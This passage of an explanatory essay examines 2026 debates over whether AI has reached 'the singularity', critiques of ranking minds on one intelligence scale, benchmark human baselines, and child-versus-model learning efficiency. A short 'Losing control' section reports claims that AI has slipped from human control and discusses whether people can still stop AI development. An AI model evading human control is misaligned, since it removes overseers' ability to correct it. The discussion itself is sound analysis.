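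Roman Yampolskiy replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." This is correct if "singularity" means an intelligence explosion or superintelligence, but wrong if it means accelerating change, because Kurzweil defines the Singularity as a period of extremely rapid progress. Yampolskiy and Altman could therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about this claim if they define the word differently.

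Nick Bostrom compared the present to a fall into a black hole. In the fullest version of his remark, in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, a person who crosses the event horizon can never return, but "everything still seems the same as before". The image fits because Bostrom is describing a point of no return, not a limit to what outsiders can foresee. If he is right, the apparent normality of daily life is no evidence that we have not crossed it. However, he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements from experience while in use.

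The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks people will recognize the singularity only in hindsight. An exponential curve looks the same from every point on it, he told Live Science, so feeling that we are at a critical point is bad evidence that we are. This is a good reason to distrust impressions, including those of people who run AI companies. The argument applies less to measurements that compare growth rates in different periods, as METR's did.

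The psychologist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined the term. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tried several definitions and found that none fitted. He argued that people had not merged with computers and could still switch AI off, and that employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring again. The hiring figures show how useful companies find AI at its present cost. That is a fair answer to talk of an age of abundance, but it has little to do with any of the nine meanings.

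Marcus's best argument is that AI does not meet Good's definition, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier listed ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should be able to do, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. In the summer of 2026, Marcus judged that AI could do at most two of them. OpenAI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, so that count may be out of date, but even five out of ten would be well short of Good's definition. Marcus considered Hassabis's "foothills" a safer description.

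Klainerman, writing in October, wanted to see a system that sustains its own improvement given only computing resources, power and data, not just faster research. He compares this to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where researchers have produced many of the components but cannot get them to sustain one another. AlphaEvolve, which improves algorithms used in training its own underlying language model, would be one such component. The analogy is useful because automating many tasks does not necessarily produce a system that can improve itself without people. Research that still involves people can become much faster, so Klainerman can be right about autonomy even if AI research is accelerating.

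On Lex Fridman's podcast on 23 March 2026, Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human abilities in all areas, already existed. A few months later, The Week reports, he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". These claims can both be true, since a machine might match people without surpassing them. But Chalmers argued that machines more intelligent than any person would follow human-level AI within decades unless something prevented it. Huang would have to reject that step, or else mean less by "AGI" than Chalmers means by human-level AI.

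People who define the singularity in the same way can still disagree about whether it has begun. TechCentral asked two South African experts, Steven Boykey Sidley and Benjamin Rosman, and both chose recursive self-improvement as the test. Sidley thought AI had passed it, because he expected Claude to design and write the next version of Claude. Rosman would not say so confidently. He thought it would be an important step if AI began "materially accelerating the creation of better AI", and METR's report three months later suggests that this has happened at Anthropic. Rosman also warned that outsiders would depend on what the companies chose to disclose, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report later showed.

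### Losing control

Some of the argument in 2026 was about human control, which is not on Sandberg's list. The technology analyst Brian Jackson told *Fortune* that a singularity would involve AI "setting its own goals and intents". The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything". After a security breach that summer, the author James Barrat sided with Altman because he believed that AI had "slipped from our control".

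Whether people can control AI is a separate question from the nine meanings. An intelligence explosion could happen even if the machines had no desires of their own, as long as people instructed each generation to build the next. People can also lose control of something far less capable than themselves, as they sometimes do with computer viruses. Jackson's and Agrawal's remarks are therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, and Barrat's is weak evidence for one. Whether humans can still stop AI development is an important question that needs its own evidence.

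### Whether to keep the word

Sandberg mentions critics who would avoid the term, and the announcements of 2025 and 2026 strengthen their case, because a speaker can defend "we are in the singularity" as a remark about fast progress while listeners take it to mean that superintelligence has arrived.

The alternative terms have problems too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios, but this commits him to one growth curve, and the intelligence-explosion models predict faster ones. Pesce (2026) calls the present "peri-singular", meaning a gradient and not a point, but the term only makes sense to people who already know what a singularity is. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, found no agreement on what "AGI" means either, and cited recent research papers that contradicted Huang.

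It may be too late to retire the word. In November 2026 *Fortune* published a package of articles called "Welcome to the Singularity". One of them, *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), collects views on machine consciousness, merging brains with AI and giving AI good values. None of these subjects is among Sandberg's nine meanings of the word, so writers are still extending it to new ones.

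People who keep using the word "singularity" can at least state what they mean by it. The blogger kmoptimal (2026), in *I’ve Started Saying “The Singularity” Without Irony*, uses it partly for the process of "becoming an AI-directed civilization", which a critic can examine and dispute. The technology writer Kevin Kelly admits he confused a phase transition with an intelligence explosion, and now thinks people should separate them because the first could happen long before the second. "Singularity" is still useful as a name for this family of ideas, but for a claim about what is happening now, a narrower statement is better. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, for example, can be stated without the word, and other researchers could check it if Anthropic gave them the data.

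## Whether humans and machines can be ranked on one scale

Good's ultraintelligent machine has to surpass people at every intellectual activity, and Vinge's limit on prediction begins when minds greater than ours exist. Both ideas require comparing machines with people, though the claim that technological progress is accelerating does not. Several philosophers and computer scientists object that "more intelligent than humans" has no definite meaning. If they are right, nobody can say whether such a machine exists until somebody replaces the phrase with a more exact one.

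### The linear model of intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make this objection most fully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject what they call the linear model, which assumes that every intelligent being has a place on a single line from less to more intelligent. On this model, a chess program is near the bottom however well it plays, because it does only one thing. Artificial general intelligence is roughly level with humans, and superintelligence is far above humans. The model doesn't cover how fast machines improve, but anyone who predicts exponential growth in intelligence relies on it, because a growth curve needs a single quantity to plot.

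Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize "human-level" as a standard partly because it shifts. People stop treating an ability as a mark of intelligence once machines have it, as happened with chess.

The idea of overall intelligence is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh strengths against weaknesses. Suppose a machine scores 95 out of 100 for writing programs, 90 for recalling facts and 30 for handling objects, while a person scores 40, 50 and 95. With equal weights, the machine averages 72 and the person 62. If handling objects counts for half the total and the others a quarter each, the machine averages 61 and the person 70. Any exact formula for overall intelligence is arbitrary, since another that is about as plausible could give a very different answer.

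The third fault, stated more cautiously, is that the standard is unprincipled. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, even though they are bad at human skills such as spelling, so it is unclear why humans should set the standard. People learn language easily but reason poorly about abstract propositions and can hold very little in working memory, so a standard based on human abilities favors what our species happens to do well.

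Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single underlying capacity produces success in every field. If one did, researchers could try to measure it directly, and these faults would matter less. Recognizing objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but there is no obvious reason to group it with solving word puzzles. IQ tests do not settle the matter. Language models score above the human average on them, but few people would conclude from this alone that the models are human-level. A high IQ score may go together with wider abilities in people, but that does not show that it would in machines.

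One proposal is to treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. The wider the range of goals and environments, the more general the intelligence. There are vast numbers of both and no neutral way to list or weigh them, so intelligence has many dimensions and no natural way to combine them into one score. Humans cover only a small part of the range. For example, we cannot sense electric fields in water, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

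### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer to compare minds by how similar they are to ours rather than rank them. They call an intelligence familiar if it acts as people do or works by the same mechanisms, and strange otherwise. Dogs are more familiar than octopuses, and AI is stranger than either because it did not evolve and has none of the needs that animals share. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject.

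They build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI with this mixture of abilities a "savant system". Schneider warns that people who expect machines to become humanlike first and superintelligent later may be surprised, because a machine could become far better than people at many things without ever resembling an ordinary person.

Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program will label it as something else entirely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to features that are present in the images but invisible to people. Critics took such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing, but humans also make predictable mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes that humans lack general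 intelligence. A single result, whether a bizarre failure or an excellent score, therefore cannot settle whether a system is highly intelligent.

This is a good rule for judging a mind as a whole. It is less reassuring to someone who needs a particular job done, because a blind spot matters a great deal if the job requires the missing ability.

### Other arguments against a ladder

In his 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kevin Kelly called "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept. He challenged readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. Biologists have no measurement for ranking them. A squirrel can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind, each with its own strengths, rather than one that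 surpasses humans. The Sydney researchers Riemer and Peter also deny that there is a single scale.

In *Complementary Intelligence* (2026), Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games, pictures each kind of intelligence as an arrow with a length and a direction. Human intelligence, chess programs and language models point in different directions, so progress in one direction may count for little in another. He says AI surpassed human intelligence long ago, and many times, because machines passed people at calculation and factual recall. He also says it never will, in the sense that no machine is likely to have exactly the human combination of abilities.

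The last part of his answer does not follow from the geometry. An arrow pointing 60 degrees away from the human one extends half its length in the human direction. If it is ten times as long as ours, it reaches five times as far as we do in our own direction. A machine can therefore surpass people at what people do without being like them.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh is willing to assume that intelligence is measurable, but he asks which human level a machine would have to pass. Human intelligence varies from person to person, he observes, so the threshold might be the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. He sees no reason to think that runaway growth begins at either level, though he still expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years. His criticism weakens arguments that treat the human level as a natural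 tipping point. It has less force against Chalmers's version, which compares machines with human AI designers on the ability to design AI.

A different objection is that the individual is the wrong thing to compare. *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that human intelligence is collective and embodied. Scientists depend on shared language, methods and institutions, and groups can outperform their best members. The paper therefore calls the comparison a category error. It adds that AI systems process information in isolation and do not cooperate, but companies now run thousands of agents on parts of the same problem. Whether or not this counts as cooperation, one can compare a group of agents with a group of people. The argument is a good reason to choose the right human counterpart for a machine, but it does not show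 that every comparison is impossible.

### The problem of units

Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all minds, they would still not know how much more intelligent one was than another. Ord treats this as a separate problem, which people notice much less often. Many sets of numbers fit the same ranking, so a ranking is not enough to tell whether intelligence is growing linearly or exponentially.

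Chess shows the difference. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings determines the odds that one will beat the other. Ignoring draws,

odds of winning = 10^(rating gap / 400)

A player with a lead of 400 rating points wins ten games for every one lost, and a player with a lead of 800 wins a hundred. If a program gains 120 points every two years, its rating rises linearly, but its odds against an opponent who never improves grow exponentially, doubling every two years. Both descriptions are correct, and neither scale is obviously the true one.

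Walsh makes the same complaint about definitions of the singularity that require intelligence to grow exponentially, since anyone can turn an exponential into a straight line by taking its logarithm. The problem also applies to faster-than-exponential growth. In Ord's example, an index's monthly growth rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent and so on, but the logarithm of the index grows only with the square of time.

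Some conclusions hold on many scales. If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Ord calls two measures "similar" when growth without limit in either implies growth without limit in the other. If one measure has a finite-time singularity, so does any similar measure, however differently the two grow beforehand.

Other pairs of measures are not similar. Suppose a machine gets 90 percent of its tasks right and its score rises by two percentage points a year.

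| Year | Tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

Like von Foerster's formula for world population, the last column follows a hyperbola, and it becomes infinite in year five. The only change that year is that the machine stops making mistakes on this kind of task. Ord compares this to the first mathematical solution for a black hole, which had one singularity at the centre and another at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that the second came only from their choice of coordinates. He warns that the time horizon, a popular measure based on the length of tasks that AI can complete, behaves somewhat like the last column.

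METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast also depends partly on the scale used for test scores, because it is based on the slope of those scores. A different scale could make the factor larger or smaller than two. However, a smooth change of scale would not create a sudden bend in the line, so the evidence that something changed around October 2025 is stronger than the evidence about how much it changed.

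### A machine that is better at everything

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on a Princeton University blog. He accepted that intelligence may have many dimensions but denied that this makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. He gave the example of playing centre field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, hitting accurately, hitting with power and other skills. Every major-league centre fielder is better at it than Felten, because each of them beats him at every skill.

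This reply disposes of the problem of weights. Let a machine's scores be m₁, m₂ and so on up to mₙ, and a person's h₁ to hₙ. If every m is greater than the matching h, then

w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ > w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

for any positive weights w. People who disagree about which abilities matter most would still agree about which of the two is ahead.

The reply does require an agreed list of abilities. As one of Felten's readers objected, we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence. Omitting even one ability could change the result. The machine in the earlier example beats the person at programming and recall, and the result becomes unclear only if the list also includes handling objects.

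Kelly doubts that any machine could surpass people on every dimension of intelligence, because engineers cannot optimize everything at once. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to keep some advantages as long as brains and computers work differently. These are predictions about AI that don't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. Trade-offs limit what one can do with fixed resources, but a machine may have far more resources than a brain. It can also use specialized programs. A language model that consults a chess program, for example, plays chess as well as that program.

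Google DeepMind researchers have proposed a practical version of the comparison. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties:

- perception, generation, attention, learning and memory
- reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the other eight.

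Burnell and colleagues would give machines and a large, representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same unpublished tasks, and report the percentage of people whom the machine outperforms on each of ten faculties. A machine above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on every faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it. Burnell and colleagues note that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability. A sample of a thousand adults would probably include no leading mathematician, so the method is better suited to finding human-level systems than superintelligent ones. The researchers also say that good tests are still scarce for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

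Felten's reply preserves Good's definition and, more loosely, the usual definition of superintelligence. The usual definition requires superiority in "virtually all" domains of interest, so people could still argue about which exceptions matter. But the reply doesn't give a date when machines overtake people, and Felten expects them to do so gradually, in one dimension after another. It also doesn't show how fast intelligence is growing, because being ahead on every dimension shows only who ranks higher, not by how much.

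### Scores that go together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists find a single score useful. If machine abilities were also correlated, a single score might be useful for machines too. Two kinds of correlation are relevant here, and they support different conclusions.

One question is whether machines struggle with the same tasks as people. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI can build agents for business users, had two people attempt each task and compared their scores with those of an AI agent. The scores correlated strongly across tasks, at about 0.81, where 1 is a perfect correlation. However, the participants were allowed to use Claude Opus 4.8, the same model the agent used, which may explain some of the correlation.

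Agreement also appears on simpler tasks such as addition and anagrams, where language models succeed less often as difficulty rises. But there are exceptions. The psychologist Chaz Firestone mentions machines that solve college-level mathematics but can fail to add seven ones together.

When people and machines find the same tasks hard, a researcher can rank those tasks by difficulty and see how far each side gets. This produces a common scale for one kind of task, but it does not show that a machine good at business software will also be good at diplomacy.

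A single overall score makes sense only if abilities correlate across systems, so that a system ahead in one field is usually ahead in others. This is most plausible for successive models from the same company, which have similar designs and training, and least plausible for a person and a language model, because they acquired their abilities in different ways.

An intelligence explosion does not require machines and humans to be comparable on one scale. Each generation of AI has to be better than the last at designing AI, so a score that works only for related machines may be enough to track the improvement. Such a score cannot show when machines surpass people.

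### Comparing results instead of minds

The economist Noah Smith thinks it hardly matters how machines think. "Intelligence is as intelligence does," he writes in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026). A submarine can go faster than any fish, though it does not paddle with fins. AI wins gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solves difficult open problems, and most people can do neither.

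*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (Subasioglu and Subasioglu, 2025) distinguishes human-like from human-level intelligence. A human-like machine thinks by processes similar to ours, whereas a human-level one performs as well as we do. A machine can be either without being the other. The strangeness of AI is therefore a good reason to deny that it is human-like, but it does not show how well the AI performs.

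Comparisons of results can still mislead. In *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Steve Newman (2025) points out that people are astonishingly bad at some tasks. He estimates that multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations. A cheap phone can do more of these multiplications in a second than a person could do in a lifetime. The task is not deep, but evolution did not prepare us for it. When a machine beats people, the result may therefore reflect human weakness as much as machine strength.

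Another advantage of Smith's submarine example is that everyone accepts the units for speed. Comparisons of intellectual work often have to use units such as hours or dollars, and the choice of unit can reverse the result. When Newman wrote in February 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had scored 92 percent on a public set of visual puzzles, at about $2,900 per puzzle. Newman could usually see the key idea in five to ten seconds. If his time were worth $50 an hour, ten seconds would cost 14 cents, about 20,000 times less. AI has since become much cheaper, but the example shows why a comparison needs to include cost.

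Looking at results works well when the singularity is defined as accelerating progress, because that definition concerns what technology achieves and doesn't require ranking minds. It also works for an intelligence explosion if researchers can measure how much each generation of AI contributes to the next. For superintelligence, it covers only the results someone has measured.

A single scale helps least with Vinge's prediction limit. Repeated defeats could show that people fail to anticipate a machine's actions, but Vinge also thought that some minds would be beyond human understanding. Defeats alone wouldn't show that, because a person can lose to a chess program and still understand all of its moves afterwards.

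### What makes a comparison fair

"Human-level" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which humans, what task, how much time and which tools. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes a similar point formally about generality: a claim that a system is generally intelligent is undefined unless it specifies the set of tasks, how often each kind occurs, how performance is scored and what resources the system may use. A small change in the mix of tasks can make the claim false if it adds tasks the system fails.

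The result of a comparison between humans and machines depends most on which people are chosen. *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive* (Collins, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which raters judged 78 percent of ChatGPT's answers to medical questions good or very good, compared with 22 percent of the answers physicians had written on Reddit, a public discussion site. The study is evidence that ChatGPT could write better replies than doctors write on a forum, but not that it was better than doctors in a clinic.

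Typical adults are the wrong standard for specialized knowledge. Most people outside Canada cannot name the leaders of all ten provinces, but someone who can is not superhuman. By Newman's strict but clear standard, a machine is superhuman at an exam only if no person could do better, even after careful preparation.

Researchers can also judge other minds against an inflated idea of human competence, a habit the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. Critics scrutinize the machine's mistakes without checking whether people make them too. A human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group on the same test, guards against this, but many baselines are poor. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, by Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that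 found samples that were small or chosen for convenience, people and models taking different versions of a test, and results reported without stating their uncertainty.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing AI experiments, shows how much work a good human baseline takes. The researchers recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and paid each to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted every task, with the same computing power and time as the AI, and the best attempt became the baseline. Using the best attempt favours people, because the better of two experts would beat a single attempt by an equally skilled machine two times out of three.

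*AppSci-Bench* compares each human attempt with the average of three successful attempts by the agent, so the comparison leaves out how often the agent failed. On most tasks the agent did worse than the better of the two human participants. But there were only two participants, and they had a flexible limit of four hours, so the results are weak evidence of what skilled workers can do in general.

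Tools make humans and machines harder to compare. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, because that is how people use it. They admit that this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Giving people the same tools makes the test fairer, but a person with an AI assistant is no longer a purely human baseline. In *TasteVal*, the experts had an AI to write their code but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. This separated the ability being tested from the AI's help more cleanly than *AppSci-Bench* did.

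One can also compare an AI system with an organization instead of a person. This answers Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's objection. For large projects, firms are often the better comparison.

Even with the right people and tools, a low score may have more than one cause. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* separates what a mind knows (its competence) from what it shows in a test (its performance). Babies, for example, know something about gravity but still drop their favourite toys because they have poor control of their hands. When psychologists show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it for longer, as if surprised.

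Sometimes a difference in performance remains even when the test is made fairer. Chimpanzees cannot speak English, but this may be only because their vocal tract cannot produce the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability for language.

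Firestone suggests that researchers can compare people and machines on equal terms by giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. For example, human eyes see sharply only at the centre of their view, whereas a program may receive the whole picture in equal detail. A program may also have to choose from a fixed list of labels, while a person can answer freely. Either difference could lead a person and a program to give different answers even if they had the same knowledge.

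A machine may also fail a test because its training did not cover the subject. Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue that test scores always mix capacity with exposure, and that outsiders cannot separate the two because AI companies do not publish their training data. A high score may likewise mean only that the answers were in the training data. Burnell and colleagues recommend unpublished tests, which make this less likely but do not show what a machine could have learned if someone had taught it.

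Readers can judge a human baseline only if they know how it was measured. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, recommends that AI developers state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had, and how the participants' test differed from the machine's.

### A scale made from the share of people who succeed

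Romero and colleagues try to give different abilities a common unit. They measure the difficulty of a question by how rare success on it is:

L = −log_B(p)

A question's level is L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of the world's population who would answer it correctly and B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, one that only one in a hundred can answer is at level 2, and one that half of all people can answer is at about level 0.3. A machine that usually succeeds at level 2 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge is more exceptional in knowledge, because fewer people can answer questions at level 4.

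Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues estimate p. They started with real results from five sources, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large medical study. A language model rated each question from 0 to 5 on how much it required each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Other language models then received the question, a description of the people who had attempted it, and their success rate. From these, the models estimated the success rate for all of humanity.

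The researchers next checked whether the rated levels matched this estimated rarity. With base 10, each step up should make success ten times rarer. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of rarity at each level. If the line has slope m, the correct base is 10^m, so a slope of 1.5 gives a base of about 32. The bases differed widely. The table shows what they imply at level 3 for a world population of 8.1 billion.

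| Ability | Fitted base | Share who succeed at level 3 | People worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (how much material a task involves) | 32 | 1 in 33,000 | 250,000 |
| Attention | 17 | 1 in 4,900 | 1.6 million |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | 1 in 300 | 27 million |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 1 in 130 | 61 million |

Without this correction, "level 3" would be about 250 times rarer for volume than for knowledge. For comprehension and spatial reasoning, the base was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were barely harder for people. For social understanding, questions with higher ratings were actually easier, probably because there were too few examples at the higher levels. After calibration, current AI ranked higher relative to people in knowledge than in the other dimensions.

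To test the estimates, Romero and colleagues gave language models the success rate of one group, such as younger people, and asked for the rate among everyone who had taken the test. On ICAR, a set of public reasoning tests, the models' answers were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, while using the group's own rate as the estimate gave an error of nearly 7 points. On TIMSS, the models were wrong by 12 to 16 points, and their estimates correlated less closely with the true rates (0.5 to 0.7) than the groups' own rates did (about 0.83).

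Even the better result is too rough for rare abilities. An overestimate of three percentage points barely changes the level when the true success rate is 50 percent, but it moves a question from level 2 to level 1.4 when the true rate is 1 percent. The same error matters even more at level 3, where the true rate is only 0.1 percent. The estimates are therefore least reliable at the difficult end of the scale, where comparisons with advanced AI matter most. The tests also never checked an estimate for the whole world, because no worldwide data exist.

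An ability can also be rare without being difficult. Fewer than a million people speak Welsh, which puts it at about level 4 in base 10, but small children in Wales learn it without much trouble. For knowledge in particular, a high level may only mean that few people have encountered the subject. This could explain part of AI's lead in knowledge, since language models train on far more text than anyone could read.

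The method gives abilities a common unit, which improves on averaging unrelated test scores. But it does not supply the weights needed to combine a profile into one total, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main objection still applies. The scale also stops at the top of the human range. In base 10, a task that only one living person can do is at level 9.9, and a task that nobody can do has no level because zero has no logarithm. The scale could therefore show a machine catching up with the best human, but not how far ahead it went afterwards.

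## How humans and machines learn

Sample efficiency is how much skill a learner gains from a given amount of experience. A test score shows what the learner can do, but not how much experience it needed. Sample efficiency matters for an intelligence explosion because a machine that needs enormous numbers of examples will struggle where examples are scarce, as they are in new research.

### From speech and from text

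Babies begin to learn language by noticing which sounds go together. In 1996 the psychologists Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of unbroken artificial speech, made of four invented words in random order. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one, but any of three syllables could follow the end of a word. The babies later listened longer to sequences that crossed a word boundary than to the invented words, so they had picked up the pattern.

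Children then connect words with things, helped by adults who look at a thing, point to it and name it. They also learn by doing something, such as dropping a cup or pulling a cat's tail, and seeing what happens. Once they understand speech, someone can teach them a rule in one sentence, and they may remember it for life.

The first stage of training a language model, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), resembles what the babies did. The network's error is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. The error is about 0.7 when p is 0.5 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The computer moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error.

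Later training is more like practice. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and the computer adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. An attempt may run to thousands of tokens and receive only a single mark, right or wrong. A human teacher can point to the line with the mistake, but this mark does not show which step was responsible, so this kind of training needs many attempts.

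### Counting the words

A typical English-speaking child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. Reading for an hour a day would add about 4 million a year. The psychologist Michael Frank estimated in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) that language models received 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as children.

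The gap has since widened. The Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3, released in April 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or about 320,000 times what the twelve-year-old at the top of the range has heard. At 7 million words a year, a child would need almost four million years to hear that many. The leading American companies do not publish comparable figures.

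Researchers have tried to find out how much of this text is necessary. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, in which entrants train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder version. On the competition's tests, the winning design in the first year outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many of these tests concern grammar. One, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and a model passes if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability.

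So a network can learn most of English grammar from about as much language as a child receives, but under more generous conditions. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that entrants may use unlimited computing power and go through the text ten times, for up to a billion words of practice. The text was also unlike what children hear. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) counts only 39 percent of the material from the competition's first year as plausible for a child, and the rest included Wikipedia.

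Later entrants improved the training method. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word contest learned by filling in hidden words, and its method changed which words to hide during training. Conversation has proved harder to learn than grammar. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that neither training on dialogue nor rewards modelled on child development produced a good conversational partner. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the 2026 contest, which adds Dutch and Chinese because most of the evidence so far concerns English.

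These results make the ratio of 320,000 less informative than it looks. A model like Qwen3 uses its trillions of words to learn chemistry, law, programming and more than a hundred languages, none of which a twelve-year-old is expected to know. For grammar alone, the machine's disadvantage may be as small as about tenfold. However, nobody has shown that a model can acquire a child's understanding of everyday life from only as many words as a child encounters.

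### Whether evolution counts as training

One reply is that children are born with brains shaped by hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and perhaps that history corresponds to a model's training on text.

The human genome is too small to list the strength of every connection in the brain, the way a file of trained weights does for an artificial neural network. It has about 3.1 billion letters, each with four possibilities, so it can hold at most 6.2 billion bits, or less than 800 megabytes. A brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 for every bit. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck". Genes can still supply rules for wiring a brain. Humans and chimpanzees differ in about 35 million single letters, which hold around 9 megabytes. Even allowing for longer insertions and deletions, whatever genetic differences let humans,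 but not chimpanzees, learn language must fit in a small amount of data.

A small file can still be very valuable. The code that defines a neural network and its training procedure takes up a few megabytes at most, but the trillions of words of training text would be useless without it. Evolution may have found a far better learning procedure than engineers have, along with innate habits such as attending to faces and voices. In that case, the closest counterpart to evolution is the work of AI researchers, and a fair comparison would count both or neither. Evolution would then help to explain why children need so little data, but it would not substitute for the words they never encounter.

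### Sight, touch and action

Children also learn from their senses. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes a second, or about 115 trillion bytes in total. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which at four bytes each is 144 trillion bytes. By this measure, a small child and a large model have received about the same amount of data.

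Most of those visual bytes are redundant, however, because one moment looks much like the next. Children born blind receive none of them and still learn to speak fluently, sometimes with a modest delay in their first words. Sight therefore cannot be the main reason children need so few words to learn a language, though it surely helps them learn about objects and space.

Machines can learn the meanings of some words from recordings of a child's view of the world. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore from age six months to two years. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The recordings covered only about 1 percent of the child's waking life. However,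 when the 2024 BabyLM contest offered entrants pictures along with text, none of them beat the organizers' baseline models.

Acting may matter more to learning than the amount of data. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel-like device. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens developed normal visual control of their movements, while the passengers at first did not put out a paw when approaching a surface or avoid an apparent drop. A child, like the walking kittens, chooses what to look at and what to try. A language model in its first stage of training is more like the passengers, because it has no influence on which text it is given next, though practice on rewarded tasks gives it some influence over what it learns from.

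### Learning from the prompt

A trained model can learn from examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it. Tom Brown and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). Given the definition of an invented word, the model could use the word sensibly in a new sentence. Its weights did not change, so the definition was available to it only while it remained in the prompt.

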